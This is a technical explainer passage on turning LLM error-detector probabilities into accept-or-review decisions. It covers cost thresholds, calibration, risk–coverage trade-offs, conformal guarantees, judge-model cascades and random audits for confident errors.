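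Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using data on how often restarts from wrong solutions succeeded. For the larger model, the original probe scored a solution that went irreversibly wrong partway through above a recoverable one in 76% of pairs, compared with 40% for the second probe. But the second probe was 2.5 points worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If the two probes miss different errors, combining them might catch more than either does alone, even though they use the same inputs. The evidence comes from one model family on hard mathematics, and for about half of the solutions the software read the final hidden state from an earlier step than intended.

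## How should the probability decide which answers to trust?

A probability is useful only if it changes what someone does with the answer. Usually the choice is between accepting the answer and paying for a review. The right cutoff for accepting an answer depends on how much harm an error would do and how much a review costs. A detector that is overconfident near the cutoff can leave a user worse off than reviewing every answer.

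### The cost threshold

Suppose an accepted error costs $c_e$, a review costs $c_r$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average, so accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If an error carries a loss of 20 and a review a loss of 1, the threshold for accepting an answer without review is a 0.95 probability that it is correct. Accepting an answer at 0.97 has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from a review. Accepting one at 0.90 has an expected loss of 2. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often trace this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to decide.

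The threshold falls if reviews catch fewer errors or cost more. A reviewer who catches only 80% of errors avoids only 80% of their cost, so the threshold drops to $1 - 1/(0.8 \times 20)$, or about 0.94. When reviewers have a backlog, each review also delays later questions, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts that delay as part of the review's cost. If the delay raises the cost of a review from 1 to 2, the threshold for a reviewer who catches every error falls to 0.90.

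### What an overconfident detector costs

The two-level detector from the first section outputs 0.9 for 500 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.5 for another 500, of which half are right. Its inflated copy outputs 0.99 and 0.8 for the same two groups. Both rank the answers identically, but at a threshold of 0.95, the original accepts none of them and the copy accepts the first 500.

| | Calibrated detector | Inflated detector |
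|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 0 | 500 |
| Errors among them | 0 | 50 |
| Cost of reviews | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost of errors | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total cost implied by the outputs | 1,000 | 600 |

With the inflated detector, the user expects to save 400 but loses 500. Recalibration can cause the same harm if the labels come from a different domain. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, Platt scaling fitted on other domains raised the cost of decisions at a fixed threshold.

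Outputs that are too low do less damage here than outputs that are too high, because an unnecessary review adds a loss of at most 1. Accepting an answer whose true probability of being correct is 0.7 gives an average loss of 6, which is 5 more than reviewing it.

### Which uses need calibrated values

A developer with labelled answers could discover that only 90% of the answers the inflated detector scores at 0.99 are right, and move the cutoff. So how much calibration matters depends on how the developer chooses the cutoff.

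| Use | What the detector needs |
|---|---|
| Accept above a threshold computed from costs | Accurate probabilities near that threshold |
| Predict how many accepted answers will be wrong | An accurate average over the accepted answers |
| Apply different thresholds to questions with different stakes | Accurate probabilities over the whole range of thresholds |
| Review the worst 10% | A good ranking |
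| Accept above a cutoff tuned on labelled answers | A good ranking, and labels from the same kind of question |

A team that can check 100 of 1,000 answers should check the 100 with the lowest scores, but the ranking has to hold across all 1,000. If a detector ranks answers perfectly within English and within Swahili but scores every Swahili answer too high, the team will check too few Swahili answers.

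### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of answers that a user accepts, and *risk*, or selective risk, is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how risk changes as the cutoff falls and coverage grows. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with setting out this trade-off in 2010. The table shows points on the curve for the five-output detector from the calibration section, with the total cost of errors and reviews for 1,000 answers.

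| Outputs accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk | Total cost, errors at 20 | Total cost, errors at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 0.90 and above | 40% | 40 | 10% | 1,400 | 800 |
| 0.80 and above | 60% | 120 | 20% | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 and above | 80% | 190 | 24% | 4,000 | 1,150 |
| All | 100% | 300 | 30% | 6,000 | 1,500 |

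If the penalty for an error is 20, no cutoff lets this detector reduce the total penalty, because even its best group of answers is right only 95% of the time. Accepting the top 40% of answers gives the lowest total if the penalty is 5.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. An error count alone can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, withholding half of its answers at random leaves about 150 errors, but about 30% of the remaining answers are still wrong. The paper therefore compares the risk of different methods at the same coverage.

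### Tuning the cutoff to a target error rate

A user who can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to name a tolerable error rate. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs from target error rates for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored held-out answers, picked the most permissive cutoff that kept the observed error rate among accepted answers within the target, and then measured the error rate on new answers. Their *target calibration error* is the average gap between the target and the error rate on new answers, over targets from 5% to 30%.

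A method that ranked answers well did not always hit its target. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC than a probe trained on correctness (0.826 against 0.801), but it missed the targets by an average of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the probe. Entropy is especially weak at strict targets because many answers have an entropy of exactly zero. If 15% of those answers are wrong, no cutoff on entropy can bring the risk below 15%.

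For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, combining entropy with the probe lowered this floor. AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791, but the area under the risk–coverage curve improved and the average miss fell from 7.1 to 6.1 points. The test set had only 150 answers, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. Phillips and colleagues also fitted the combination on the same answers used to train the probe, which probably made the combination somewhat worse.

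Choosing a cutoff by its observed error rate is risky. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could still be 10%, since that rate would produce 5 or fewer errors about 6% of the time. Choosing the most permissive cutoff whose observed error rate is within the limit increases the risk, because it favours cutoffs that met the limit by luck.

### What a guarantee promises

The standard remedy is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, stays within the target $\alpha$. In a simple version from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) fix $K$ cutoffs in advance and compute a bound for each that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most $\delta/K$. They then choose the most permissive cutoff whose bound is at most $\alpha$. With probability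 at least $1-\delta$, accepted answers have a true error rate of at most $\alpha$, unless the procedure finds no acceptable cutoff and reports that the target is unattainable.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one, but with a poor score the procedure will accept few answers or none. The procedure also requires labeled answers. If $n$ accepted answers contain no errors, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the error rate is $1-\gamma^{1/n}$, where $\gamma$ is the allowed chance of failure. Certifying a 5% error rate with $\gamma = 0.05$ therefore requires at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, for a single cutoff, and 117 for 20 candidate cutoffs. The simpler Hoeffding bound requires 600 for a single cutoff.

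Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ is easy to forget. The algorithm printed in Dong and Shinnou's paper tries every observed score as a cutoff but computes each bound with $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$, so their theorem does not cover the algorithm.

Such methods are closely related to *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out labels to build a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. The methods above instead give the user one answer or none. Both kinds of guarantee assume that the labelled and future answers are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.

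In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated this assumption. They chose a cutoff for Qwen3-4B using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a target error rate of 10%, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials when they defined difficulty by the same score they used for the cutoff, and in 31% when they defined it by another model's score. With a separate cutoff for each difficulty level, the error rate exceeded the target in 2% of trials or fewer under both definitions.

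Changing the prompt did more damage. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers accepted under the old cutoff were wrong. New labels brought the error rate back to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Even without shift, the error rate for Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 11% of trials, although the method allows only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a finite-sample guarantee should hold at any size. More likely causes are that they tried 100 cutoffs without dividing $\delta$ by 100 and that the test sets were noisy.

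In their results, a trained detector (a linear probe) could certify only 5% of the answers, compared with 85% for the model's own token probability. They attribute this to poor calibration. But with a cutoff chosen from the scores' own quantiles, only the order of the scores affects which answers pass, so the probe must have ranked the answers badly or given many of them the same score.

### Decision models and cascades

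A *decision model* chooses among fixed labels and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. A user can use it as a detector by asking whether an answer contains an error, without supplying labelled examples. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 items from six datasets, covering five types of error, and compared them with gpt-6-sol, a general language model that states its own probabilities.

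A judge's confidence here is the probability it gives the label it chose. Four of the decision models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.083 and 0.136, and the fifth, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, had 0.187. Gpt-6-sol had 0.157. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15%, so a user is likely to learn more by labelling some of their own data than by looking up which judge is best calibrated on average.

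The decision models made between 10% and 47% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above. Cloudflare's clef, which is rarely that confident, had the lowest share. Gpt-6-luna was that confident in 65% of its verdicts, and only 77% of those were right. If a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as having to do a review, accepting one of these confident verdicts is on average 4.6 times as bad as reviewing it.

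Liu and colleagues also built a *confidence cascade*, in which one model passes its least confident verdicts to another. They put the most accurate decision model first. It passed a fixed share of the items to the second model, which could pass some to the third. Because each stage passes on a share of items rather than everything below a fixed probability, the cascade depends on how the probabilities rank the items and does not need them to be calibrated. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of clean items judged clean. The researchers chose the cascade's shares using items that were not in the test.

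| Type of error | Best decision model | Cascade | gpt-6-sol | Cascade's cost, as share of gpt-6-sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 1.3% |
| Invented or unverifiable claims | 82.7% | 84.4% | 82.0% | 3.3% |
| Conflicts with the supplied text | 82.7% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0.6% |
| Violates the instructions | 71.1% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 1.6% |

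The cascade matched gpt-6-sol on the first three types at a small fraction of the cost. Its leads there could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen and ordered the models using all the items. On self-contradictions, passing any share of the items to another model lowered accuracy, so the first model did best alone. On violated instructions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

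Shared errors are a plausible reason. On self-contradictions, more than half of the items that either the leading model or another decision model got wrong were ones that both got wrong, so a second opinion could not correct them. Weak confidence signals may also have contributed, especially on instructions.

A stronger second model can correct more. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) passed uncertain verdicts from jev, one of the same five decision models, to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per verdict. In a live test on 570 pairs of responses, jev alone chose the better response 76.1% of the time. The two models together scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6 Astra alone, but they needed GPT-6 Astra for 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee for using it on every pair.

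They too found that the cutoff has to be set for each task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra, the cascade could accept every jev verdict on one benchmark but needed a cutoff of 0.99 on another. With about 100 labels, choosing the cutoff by observed accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Using a confidence bound instead cut that risk to about 5%.

No cutoff helps if the first model is confident in its wrong answers. On general responses with no reference text to check against, jev's average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.498, which is about chance.

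### Missing labels for confident errors

A cutoff also determines which labels the developer gets. If people review only answers below 0.95, nobody finds out how many of the answers above 0.95 are wrong. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a system come from the decisions that people want to improve.

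Overconfidence is especially likely to go uncorrected because people don't review the answers the system accepts. Suppose answers in one confidence band are right 90% of the time, but the first 20 that people review all happen to be right, which has a 12% chance. The estimate is now 100%, so the system accepts every later answer in the band and never gets a label that could lower the estimate. If the estimate had been too low, reviews would have continued and raised it.

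Saketos and colleagues therefore base their system's decisions on a lower confidence bound for each band's accuracy. After 20 right answers out of 20, a 95% lower bound is only 0.86, so reviews continue. This prevents most premature acceptance. But once the bound passes the threshold, labeling for that band largely stops, and the method relies on the band's accuracy never changing. An update to the language model could easily change it.

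Low-confidence answers can also misrepresent a model's typical errors. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled records, and people checked a random sample of 293 plus 25 further records with low-confidence labels. Among the 25 low-confidence records, they removed 25 labels and added 2, which would suggest that the agent added too many labels. In the random sample, they removed 30 and added 136, so its usual mistake was leaving labels out. The researchers used only the random sample to estimate the agent's reliability.

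### Random audits

The developer can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the accepted answers. Suppose a system handles 10,000 answers a month, sends 2,000 to reviewers, and accepts the other 8,000, for which the detector's average output is 0.99. The developer audits a random 5% of the accepted answers, which is 400, and finds 32 errors. The error rate among accepted answers is about 8%, give or take 3 points, instead of the 1% implied by the average output. The audit costs 400, or 1 per answer. If each error costs 20, accepting an answer costs 1.6 on average, so reviewing all 8,000 would have been cheaper.

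The developer can't just pool the audited answers with the rest, because reviewers saw every low-scoring answer but only one in twenty of the others. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each label by the chance that someone would check that answer. The 368 right answers in the audit count 20 times each, so the estimated share of right answers is

$$\frac{1{,}200 + 20 \times 368}{10{,}000} = 0.856$$

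Without the weights, it would be 1,568 out of 2,400, or 0.65. The developer can use the same weights to refit the recalibration map, which would otherwise have no labels above the cutoff.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that such estimates require every item to have a known chance of being audited, with a minimum above zero. The model's scores need not be calibrated or unbiased. Above that minimum, the method audits an item more often the less predictable its label is. For a right-or-wrong label, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an answer at 0.5 would get about five times as many audits as one at 0.99. The minimum matters because the 0.99 may be wrong. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval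 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. The intervals also remain valid if someone checks them after every label and stops as soon as they are narrow enough.

That method targets the average over all items, though, so a developer who mainly worries about confident errors should devote more of the audit to accepted answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates a design that allows this by sampling randomly within separate confidence bands. An audit still needs many labels to show that errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, it has to check 299 of them and find no errors.
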